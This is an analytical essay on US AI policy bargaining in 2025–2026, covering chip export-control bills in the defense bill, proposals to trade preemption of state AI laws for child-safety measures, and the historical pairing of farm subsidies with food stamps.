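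Suppose a chipmaker could produce 100,000 chips and American customers wanted 80,000. The act would have let it sell the other 20,000 to China. If they had wanted 110,000, it could have sold none to China, so the act would have worked much like a ban as long as chips were scarce.

That made the act attractive to companies competing for chips. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon's cloud business reportedly did so in private. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, said that it never deprived American customers to supply others and that the act would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the act in Washington on December 3. The White House also opposed it, and negotiators dropped it after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, according to Lawfare.

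The two provisions failed for different reasons. Preemption lacked the votes. The GAIN AI Act had already passed one chamber, but the president opposed it while a few negotiators were settling the text in private.

Lawmakers could in theory have paired the GAIN AI Act with preemption of state AI laws, but if anyone proposed this, it never reached the bill. Microsoft, which had also wanted the state moratorium, would have gained from both. But the White House could keep the GAIN AI Act out without conceding anything, and it was already preparing an executive order as a partial substitute for preemption. Warren and many of the Democrats who wanted chip controls also wanted to keep state AI laws, so a trade would have required them to give up something they valued.

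### The executive order and the H200 decision

The negotiators released their text on December 7, 2025. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. On December 11 he signed the executive order on state AI laws.

A president can't displace a state law by order, so Trump worked through federal agencies and his advisers. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. Besides threatening broadband money, he told agencies to consider similar conditions on their other grants. He told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. He also asked his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress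 that would spare state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and a state's own use of AI.

The order was much weaker than a statute because states could fight every lawsuit and a later president could revoke it. But the administration made no concessions to get it, and states considering new AI laws now had to consider the risk of being sued and losing grants. Supporters of preemption therefore had a better fallback if Congress didn't pass a statute, and less reason to offer safety provisions in exchange for one.

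The H200 decision had a more direct effect on Congress. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had previously designed for the Chinese market, though it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote the new policy into a rule that let officials approve H200 sales case by case. Sellers had to certify that there were enough chips for American customers, and sales to China could be no more than half of sales in the United States.

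The first of those conditions looks a lot like the GAIN AI Act, but the department wrote the condition and can drop it.

### What the three chip bills require

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act within two weeks of Trump's announcement. As first drafted, the bill would have given Congress notice and 30 days to respond before any chip at least as capable as the H20 was sold to an adversary. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compared this to how Congress oversees arms sales. Congress can block an arms sale with a joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, and Congress has never stopped a sale this way.

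Later versions were tougher. The version Mast's committee approved in January had separate rules for two tiers of chips (w.media, *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). Banks and Warren introduced a Senate version in April. It would require the Commerce Department to make certifications and give Congress 30 days' notice before approving a license, according to FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on China. It would also ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries and speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies.

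The defense bill's version would bar chipmakers from selling chips as capable as Blackwell to China and certain other countries for at least 18 months, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The administration was already not allowing Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would take little current business from Nvidia, but it would stop the president from changing his mind about Blackwell as he did about the H200.

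The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. As introduced in 2025 by Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, it would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before companies could export them. Sellers would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its answer to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer takes t seconds to come back, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

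d ≤ ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers a second. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, since the network might just be congested. The method can therefore clear an honest buyer more easily than it can convict a smuggler, although a chip that never answers quickly would be a good reason for an inspection.

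The MATCH Act is meant to keep China from buying "chokepoint" chipmaking equipment that it can't build for itself, according to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). Much of this equipment comes from allied countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, led the Senate bill. Michael Baumgartner, who had also sponsored the bill to limit data center lawsuits, led the House version.

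The act would push allies to adopt the same controls as the United States. It would also close two gaps. Some rules apply only to named Chinese companies, so unlisted companies can still buy. Toolmakers can also keep servicing machines they have already sold, and a chip factory can't run for long without spare parts and engineers.

### The security case, the safety case and the industry's objections

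Export controls are chiefly national security measures. Their sponsors want to keep American chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems, and to keep American companies ahead. None of these bills would require American developers to test models or report incidents. The GAIN AI Act would have sent more chips to American developers, which people worried about all frontier AI would be unlikely to want.

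Some AI safety groups support the controls anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the AI Overwatch Act in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The group's president, Brad Carson, made the military argument there, calling AI chips "strategic technologies with national security implications, not ordinary exports."

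Safety advocates have other reasons. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so if only a few countries have enough of them, fewer governments need to agree on rules. A larger American lead might also give developers time to test their models properly. But American developers also compete with one another, and could just as easily use the lead to move faster.

Location checks could one day help governments verify an international agreement on AI, but China may be less willing to sign one with a country that is trying to hold back China's AI industry.

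The industry's main objection is that controls help China's own chipmakers. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, which can spend the revenue on better chips. Chinese programmers will also write software for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and Nvidia will have less money for research. This argument depends on how many good chips Huawei can make. If it can't meet demand, a ban leaves China with less computing power for as long as the shortage lasts. The MATCH Act is meant to prolong that shortage, so it reinforces the other two bills if allies cooperate. If they don't, American toolmakers will lose sales to foreign rivals and China will still get its chipmaking machines.

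Nvidia has also warned that hackers could exploit tracking features built into its chips, and that foreign customers would stop trusting the chips. Chinese regulators questioned the company in 2025 about supposed back doors in the H20. China could also retaliate, and American manufacturers depend on its rare earths. Beijing called the three bills a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to add them to the defense bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

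### The fiscal 2027 bill from June to December

The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 bill on June 4 after heated debates on the war in Iran and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee reported its own version on June 16, but Senate Democrats blocked it in July over the war. The House passed its bill on July 22 by only 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a voter identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. Even a must-pass bill can become hard to pass if leaders attach something the other party can't accept.

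The chip bills already had support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the MATCH Act in April, and AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* lists 19 Republican and nine Democratic cosponsors. By late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia had used the same approach successfully a year earlier.

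On October 29 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Jensen Huang was close to a Chinese intelligence asset. The alleged asset was Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. Megaspeed bought heavily from Nvidia and already faced allegations, which it denies, of helping to get restricted chips into China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang on November 8 and resigned on November 12. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. This account comes from *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

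The controversy also drew attention to the H200 licenses. On November 19 Mast released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 11, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China. The records were therefore better evidence of lax licensing than of chips reaching the Chinese military.

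The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, and its chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, had to clear the three bills. He cleared them on December 3. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval they needed. Scott then led a public hearing at which senators questioned Jensen Huang.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The Business Times and Techkoll's Swedish article *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) both report that the House's final version includes all three chip bills. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill on December 9, and both chambers had yet to hold final votes.

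Much of the rest of the 2027 bill has little to do with defense. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has nine divisions, including a water resources act and the Fix Our Forests Act. Water resources acts authorize levees, harbors and other projects in many members' districts. The Fix Our Forests Act is meant to speed up tree thinning and other work that reduces wildfires. None of the nine divisions is named for the SAVE America Act.

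Hawley and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, were trying to attach the STOP CSAM Act to the same defense bill. The act would let victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse. Durbin, who retires in January, urged colleagues to pass the defense bill partly for this reason, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026).

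The main objection concerns encrypted messages, which a platform can't read. *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026) explains that recklessness usually means disregarding a known, substantial risk. Civil liberties groups fear that companies will weaken their encryption to avoid claims of recklessness. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned of this again on December 4 in *Congress Could Put Encrypted Messaging at Risk in Next Week's Defense Vote* (Mullin, 2026).

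The measure was in a weak position because it was part of a proposed manager's amendment to the Senate bill, and the House had passed nothing like it. The negotiators worked from the Senate committee's June bill and the House's July bill, so they would have had to add it. Its inclusion in the December 8 text was still unconfirmed on December 9.

### Whether anyone paid for the chip controls

The water and forestry acts give members more reasons to vote for the defense bill, and therefore for the chip controls inside it. Their inclusion isn't evidence of a trade, because both acts had their own supporters, who needed a larger bill to attach them to as much as the chip bills' supporters did. Zengerle (2026) reports in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* that negotiators also dropped provisions to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely.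 That may have been a concession, but there is no obvious reason why opponents of those provisions would have been the people resisting chip controls.

The chip controls might themselves have been a concession to Democrats, whose votes Republicans needed in the Senate. Democrats had already blocked one version of the bill there, and Warren was a leading sponsor of the AI Overwatch Act. But Banks, Cotton and Ricketts also wanted the controls, so Republican leaders would have been conceding something that many Republicans already supported.

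The chip bills show the clearest signs of bargaining. The Senate's AI Overwatch Act offered companies faster exports to allies. The ban in the defense bill may last only 18 months, whereas a bill Ricketts introduced in December 2025 would have blocked advanced chip sales for 30 months. These look like ordinary compromises over how strict the controls should be, and they required no one to concede anything on another subject.

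The Nvidia controversy probably mattered more. The GAIN AI Act had also had sponsors in both parties and a place in the defense bill, but Nvidia and the White House still got it removed at the end. In November 2026 it became much harder for a Republican to help Nvidia in that way. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many Republicans signaling support for tighter controls as the controversy grew. The controversy can't explain why the bills were under consideration, since committees had approved two of them by April and lawmakers moved to add all three to the defense bill in July. Huang's public hearing also can't explain Scott's approval, which came first.

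The election also changed what opponents could expect if they kept the controls out of this bill. Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers from January and could bring the controls back within months, perhaps in a stricter form. Trump could still veto the defense bill, but he would run the same risk. The election and the controversy came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

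Safety advocates can have a bill ready in case a scandal breaks. When the Nvidia story broke, the chip bills had agreed texts, sponsors in both parties and a larger bill to carry them, and lacked only one chair's approval. If an AI developer had been caught hiding a dangerous test result that week, Congress would have had no safety bill as close to ready to add. Warner's bill was blocked and Cruz's was unfinished. Any testing requirement would also probably have had to get past Cruz, whereas the chip bills went through Scott.

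## Limits on state AI laws offered for child safety rules in 2026

In 2025 supporters of preempting state AI laws failed to attach preemption to a budget bill and then to the defense bill. In 2026 the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and other measures that Marsha Blackburn wanted in exchange for her help overriding some state AI laws. No such exchange had become law by early December. The House passed a package of children's bills without AI preemption in June, and a Senate committee approved KOSA as a separate bill in August.

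### Blackburn's draft and the White House framework

On March 18, Blackburn released a draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which combined preemption with several of her earlier bills. Duball explains in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* that the draft drew on KOSA for its rules on children and on the NO FAKES Act, which would give people legal control over AI copies of their voice and appearance. AI developers would owe users under 17 a duty of care. Chatbot companies would have to check users' ages with a government ID or another reasonable method, and remind users that they aren't talking to a human. Families could sue over harm to children from badly designed AI, and websites would lose their legal shield under Section 230.

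In exchange, the draft offered the White House little preemption. Section 1701 would preserve "generally applicable" state AI laws. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, expected state rules on bias audits, automated decisions and transparency to survive, so companies in Colorado, Illinois and New York would still have to follow them. On her reading, most state AI rules would have stayed in force under Blackburn's "one federal rulebook." A court might read "generally applicable" more narrowly, since a law written only for AI isn't "general" in the usual sense.

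The White House published its own framework later that month. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes it as four pages of recommendations to Congress, with no legal force. The White House wanted uniform national rules, fewer state laws, enforcement by existing agencies, and few detailed federal requirements for companies. Blackburn, by contrast, wanted many new federal duties and would have kept most state laws.

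House Republican leaders and the White House hoped to add preemption to a package of children's bills that could attract Democrats, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). The House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved such a package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, in early March without any Democratic votes.

### Which state laws would survive

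Blanket preemption displaces state AI laws in general, apart from any listed exceptions. Subject-matter preemption displaces only state laws on particular topics.

The draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June uses subject-matter preemption. It would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, the displaced laws would include California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. An Illinois law that bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions should survive, because it regulates use. Under the 2025 House moratorium, which came close to blanket preemption, states couldn't have enforced either law.

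The line between development and use is not always clear. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to direct suicidal teenagers to a crisis line seems to regulate use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. Safety groups complained that the draft would preempt more state laws than its wording suggested.

Preemption can also set a floor or a ceiling. If Congress requires parental controls for users under 17, a state could still require them for users under 18 under a floor but not under a ceiling. The version of KOSA in Blackburn's draft set a floor.

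Congress could therefore override state AI laws on some subjects and still let states exceed the federal rules on child safety. Blackburn's office seems to have meant something like this in June, when it said her package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety." The office was still negotiating the text, so nobody outside the talks could check which state laws would remain in force.

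### What each side offered in June

On June 8, Axios' *Scoop* reported that Blackburn was leading negotiations with the White House. She wanted the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification, and the White House wanted to preempt some state AI laws.

The Senate had passed KOSA 91 to 3 in July 2024, in a package with a children's privacy bill, but the House didn't take it up. According to The Washington Times (2026), House Republicans had since tried at least three times to rewrite the bill so that their own members would accept it and courts would uphold it. White House support would therefore be most useful in the House, where Trump might persuade Republicans to accept the tougher Senate text.

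Blackburn could offer her vote and some credibility with the groups she had sided with against the 2025 moratorium. She was seeking the Republican nomination for governor of Tennessee, and Zweifel-Keegan thought a new law, or Trump's endorsement, would help her campaign.

White House officials met that week with conservative advocacy groups and a group that supports victims of sexual violence, and reportedly met separately with Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. People who attended said the White House was eager to assemble a package that could pass both chambers, but it wouldn't say which individual bills it supported.

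The package might also include the App Store Accountability Act, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*. That bill would require app stores to check users' ages and get parents' consent, shifting much of this work from Meta to Apple and Google. Meta had lobbied for both that bill and AI preemption. It dropped its opposition to KOSA in mid-June, after reports of the package, according to a statement from the digital rights group Fight for the Future quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*.

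This looks like a trade, though Meta may have had other reasons. Fight for the Future, which opposes KOSA, thought Meta's support showed that it was hypocritical to call KOSA an accountability bill. But Meta could have expected KOSA to be costly and supported it anyway because it valued the other two bills more.

By June 24 the talks were going badly. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House officials disagreed about how many state laws to override, and that child safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding any. Blackburn said the White House had "signaled its support for the duty of care," the part of KOSA that the House had left out.

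### The duty of care and the House vote

The Senate's KOSA would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety. It is aimed at design features such as endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations. The House's KIDS Act would instead require "reasonable policies" on a list of harms that includes threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, and would require more parental controls.

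Suppose a platform keeps recommending extreme diet videos to a 14-year-old. Under the Senate bill, the company would probably have to change its recommendations if they were foreseeably contributing to eating disorders. Under the House bill, it would have to offer controls that limit features encouraging compulsive use, but it could leave the recommendations unchanged for children whose parents never used the controls.

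On June 22 Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey, its senior Democrat, announced a compromise on the KIDS Act. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), Pallone won privacy protections for minors, a federal registry of data brokers, and wording to let states pass stricter laws. Guthrie kept the duty of care out. The agreement also left out preemption of state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval*.

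The two sides revised the bill again on June 26. They made it somewhat stricter by deleting a clause directing platforms to consider technical feasibility when writing their policies. They also removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent and a statement that nothing in the bill required companies to weaken encryption.

The House passed the KIDS Act on June 29 by 267 to 117. Leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill needed 256 votes and got 11 more than that. Ted Lieu, who voted for it, called it "a good first step" but said he would have written it differently if Democrats had been in the majority.

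Lawmakers disagreed about how much the new wording protected the states. Senator Maria Cantwell said that the House bill's preemption language would have prevented landmark cases against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Representative Pallone replied that he had written it with the "explicit intent" of letting states enforce stronger laws, including those with a duty of care. Cantwell had reason to want clearer wording, since a judge would give more weight to the text than to Pallone's intent. Open Legal Blog Archive reports that 44 state attorneys general also asked Congress to reject the House bill in favor of the Senate's.

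### How the offer lost value

The exchange needed at least seven Democratic votes in the Senate, and Majority Leader John Thune had warned that many senators were worried about "trampling" states' rights. KOSA had 75 cosponsors by August, but they hadn't agreed to support it with AI preemption attached. Richard Blumenthal, its leading Democratic sponsor, said preemption "should not be a part of it, period."

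Democrats would have found it awkward to vote against a bill they had wanted for years. Whether they should accept preemption to get it depended on their chances of passing KOSA without it. Let K be the value of KOSA to a Democratic senator, P the harm she expects from preemption, and r the chance that KOSA becomes law anyway. She should accept the package only if

K − P ≥ rK, or P ≤ (1 − r)K

If KOSA is worth 10 to her and has a 20 percent chance of passing without a deal, she should accept preemption if she values the loss at 8 or less. If its chance of passing without a deal rises to 60 percent, she should accept only a loss of 4 or less.

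The House vote probably raised r by showing that a children's bill could pass that chamber without AI preemption. But the increase was smaller than the margin suggests, because the version the House passed had no duty of care. Blumenthal called that version "dead in the Senate." The White House could still offer to help get the duty of care through the House, provided Democrats believed Trump would press for it.

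On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA with the duty of care, Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Cantwell had worried that the chair, Ted Cruz, might bring up the House bill, but Cruz put the Senate's text to a vote. The committee also approved three other bills. One of them, Cruz's CHATBOT Act, would require AI companies to create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum (2026) in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*.

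Congress was already short of time. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 days left that year after July 21 when both chambers were due to be in session. KOSA doesn't appear to have reached a full Senate vote. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms.

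After the election, Democrats had even more reason to wait because they take over Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects states to keep their separate AI laws for now, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, published a plan for "catastrophic" AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She has already said there is no need to tie KOSA to "bad AI policy," and the White House will probably have to negotiate with her if it wants preemption in 2027.

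### The Obernolte and Trahan draft

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a different exchange, pairing preemption with federal rules for frontier AI. They and four other members, two from each party, released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4, four days before the report of Blackburn's talks.

The draft would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, into law. A later administration would then find it harder to close the center.

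Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to publish safety frameworks and address certain risks before releasing a model. They would explain in the frameworks how they judged whether a model posed a "catastrophic risk," which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The frameworks would also have to cover the security of model weights, responses to safety incidents, and risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

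A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day it broke the rules. A full year of violations could bring $365 million in fines, nearly three-quarters of annual revenue for the smallest companies covered. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it would be less than 2 percent, so the largest developers might easily afford the fines.

In return, the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois, meaning that federal rules would replace them and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

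Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran advertisements against the preemption in Trahan's home state, called it a "generational mistake" because states could no longer respond to new dangers that the federal rules missed. The three-year limit partly addresses this objection, but AI can change a lot in three years, and Congress could extend the ban when it expires.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, took the draft more seriously as a trade. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written, and he wanted Congress to fix it. The case for such a bargain centered on frontier AI doesn't depend on child safety rules.

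The White House had several reasons to prefer Blackburn's package. It was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and Trump had just signed an order making federal reviews of new frontier models voluntary. The House draft would have imposed duties, backed by daily fines, on the companies the White House was trying to free from state rules. KOSA's duties would apply mainly to social media platforms and protect children, so Republicans could more easily defend them to voters.

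Obernolte and Trahan also had less support to offer. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that Trahan was at odds with House Democratic leaders, who were preparing their own AI agenda for the midterms. Her support for the draft therefore didn't make many other Democratic votes likely. Blackburn's support, by contrast, might reassure Republicans who had joined her in opposing the moratorium.

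### Objections to the exchange

Free speech groups objected to the exchange within days of the first reports, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Age verification was a large part of their objection. A website can't identify children without checking adults too, so adults might have to show identification to read or post lawful material. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought that even the House bill, which doesn't explicitly require age checks, would push companies toward checking driver's licenses and scanning faces, because they could be sued if they misjudged who was a minor.

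Cruz pointed out that the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas age-verification law in 2025. That decision concerned pornography, which states may keep from minors, so it supports age checks much more strongly for pornography sites than for ordinary social media or chatbots. Blackburn's March draft would have limited how much data chatbot companies could collect for age checks and how long they could keep it. These limits would reduce the harm from a leak, but users would still have to identify themselves.

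The duty of care also raises a free speech problem. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression criticized the House bill, arguing that the government can punish people who misuse a website but can't redesign the places where people speak. KOSA's supporters say the duty covers a platform's design rather than what its users say. That argument is convincing for endless scrolling but less so for recommendations, since whether they contribute to a teenager's depression depends partly on the content of the posts.

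State officials had opposed this kind of exchange before Blackburn's talks began. In November 2025 the National Association of State Chief Information Officers asked Congress to reject preemption even if it came with child safety laws, because states would lose the ability to deal with "real AI risks in their communities" (StateScoop's *Congress — again — considers preempting state AI laws* prints part of the letter). Supporters could answer that Blackburn's package would override only some state laws and would set minimum federal protections for children in every state. That is a good answer for a state with no child safety law, but it wouldn't satisfy one that had to give up a rule on AI hiring software and got nothing on that subject in return.

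People closer to the industry thought Blackburn was demanding too much in return for limits on state laws. Brian McMillan of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, warned against "unworkable provisions" that would slow innovation or raise constitutional problems. Leong was concerned that the March draft would let the government ask companies deploying advanced AI systems for their code, training data and model weights. She said no American regulator had ever made a company surrender all its intellectual property on demand as a condition of operating. If she was also right that most state laws would survive, companies would be giving up a lot for little relief from those laws.

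Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with the president, Congress and the courts all involved. Two failed attempts in 2025 support his argument. But that doesn't mean any particular concession is worth making, and a company that expects to win in court against state AI laws might prefer to wait.

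### What child safety and frontier safety groups stood to gain

Child safety groups had the most to gain from Blackburn's package. Many had wanted the duty of care for years, and White House support might have got it through the House. But some distrusted the exchange. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that the White House was using KOSA as a "bargaining chip" while parents who had lost children were shut out of the talks (Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026)). The final version might also have had a weaker duty of care, and the groups would then have helped pass preemption in return for very little.

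Frontier safety groups had much less to gain from the deal. KOSA might make chatbots safer for teenagers, but it would do little to stop someone from using a model to build a weapon. In June, Blackburn's office listed protections for "kids, creators, and communities" but did not mention testing frontier models, reporting incidents or protecting model weights. Her March draft would have let the government demand information about advanced systems, but her office didn't say whether that provision was still part of the deal.

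| | Child safety groups | Frontier safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's package | Duty of care, age checks and rights over digital likenesses | No frontier duties announced, and state frontier laws possibly at risk |
| Obernolte and Trahan draft | Little new protection, but states keep laws on AI use | Federal safety duties with fines, but states lose laws on AI development for three years |

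The Obernolte and Trahan draft had the opposite problem. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control over AI but opposed its preemption of state laws, partly because those laws did far more than the draft to protect children and consumers. A single bill could combine both sets of protections, but it would impose more requirements on the industry, and the White House was already reluctant to accept strict duties on frontier developers.

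Blackburn's package could have split the coalition that defeated the moratorium in 2025. If it gave child safety groups a strong duty of care and left their state laws alone, those groups would have had little reason to hold out for a testing requirement.

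## Farm subsidies traded for food stamps and for tobacco regulation

Most of the AI trades proposed in 2025 and 2026 either failed or are too recent to judge. Two older trades have a much longer record. In both, farm-state members wanted money for growers and needed votes from members who wanted something else. City members got food stamps in return for supporting crop subsidies, an exchange that has lasted since 1964 but has become harder to maintain. Public health groups tried to get federal regulation of tobacco in return for a payment to tobacco growers. The growers got their payment in 2004, but the health groups didn't get regulation until 2009.

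### The exchange of 1964

By the early 1960s, farm-state members could no longer count on passing their own bills. *History and the 2024 House Farm Bill* (Coppess, 2024) describes how years of fighting between southern cotton and midwestern corn interests led in 1962 to the first defeat of a farm bill on the House floor.

City Democrats wanted a permanent food stamp program to help poor families buy groceries. President Kennedy had started a pilot program, but Southerners on the House Agriculture Committee kept blocking the legislation. *Fed by Reform* (Rosenfeld, 2010) quotes a February 1964 memo about five Democrats who had voted to shelve the bill. At least one of them privately said the vote was against the administration and civil rights.

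Supporters of the food stamp bill retaliated by holding up a tobacco bill in the Rules Committee. They then agreed to vote for wheat and cotton price supports in return for farm members' votes for food stamps. President Johnson, in *Statement by the President following House Action*, noted that the House had passed the food stamp bill first and the wheat and cotton bill later the same day. The farm members therefore had to trust the city members for only a few hours. The farm members could also have turned against food stamps when that bill came back from the Senate.

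The Food Stamp Act authorized $75 million for 1965, rising to $200 million for 1967. After that, city members would need a new authorization and would have to bargain with farm members again. Congress rejected an amendment that would have made the states pay much of the cost, an idea that returned in 2025.

Members talked openly about these deals, so the evidence for them is much better than for the trades researchers have inferred from statistics on farm votes. But Ferejohn (1986), in *Logrolling in an Institutional Context*, argued that saying food stamps passed "because of a logroll" explains nothing.

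His objection is based on the majority cycles that make vote trades unstable. Members who wanted neither program could have offered to vote for crop subsidies if the farm members dropped food stamps, and the city members could then have made the farm members a better offer. Some majority would always have preferred a different package, so the success of this package needs explaining.

Ferejohn (1991), in *Changes in Welfare Policy in the 1980s*, attributed much of the trade between farm subsidies and food stamps to the committee system. The agriculture committees handled both crop programs and food stamps, so they could offer city members food stamps but not job training, which belonged to the labor committees. Most agriculture committee members cared more about crop prices than food aid, and the committees wrote food stamp bills to win northern Democrats' floor votes for crop programs. Ferejohn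 thought this was why the committees had claimed food stamps and why they generally opposed giving the program up.

Weingast and Marshall also argued that committee control makes a trade safer, but they assumed that a program's supporters would run the committee. The committee members who protected food stamps mostly didn't care much about the program and protected it because they needed the votes that came with it.

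### Why the deal lasted

In 1973 Congress put food stamps into the farm bill. The House passed its version by 226 to 182, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 259*. Bob Dole, a Kansas Republican who helped arrange the pairing, said farm bills could pass the Senate because almost every senator represented farmers, but the House had too many members from cities. The rural share of the population had fallen from 36 percent in 1950 to 26 percent in 1970, according to Agri-Pulse's *Lesson 4 linking farm food programs is crucial to farm bill success* (2017). Dole had voted against food stamps in committee in 1964, according to Government Executive's *From Farm to Table* (1998).

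Because farm bills expire every few years, each side knew it would soon need the other again. If Congress does nothing, crop and dairy programs eventually revert to laws from 1938 and 1949, which could roughly double the price of milk. Neither side wants that, so Congress passes an extension when it can't agree on a new bill.

Members of Congress from cities used farm bill renewals to improve food stamps. In the mid-1970s, a family of four with a net income of $350 a month had to pay $95 for stamps worth $166, a net benefit of $71. A family that couldn't raise the $95 got nothing. The 1977 farm bill abolished the payment and gave families the $71 directly. A former Senate aide and the official who ran the program at the time both told Agri-Pulse that the change probably wouldn't have passed outside a farm bill.

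Farm members benefited too. When President George W. Bush vetoed the 2008 farm bill, the House overrode the veto 319 to 109. House Republicans split almost evenly, 99 to 96, and only 13 Democrats voted no.

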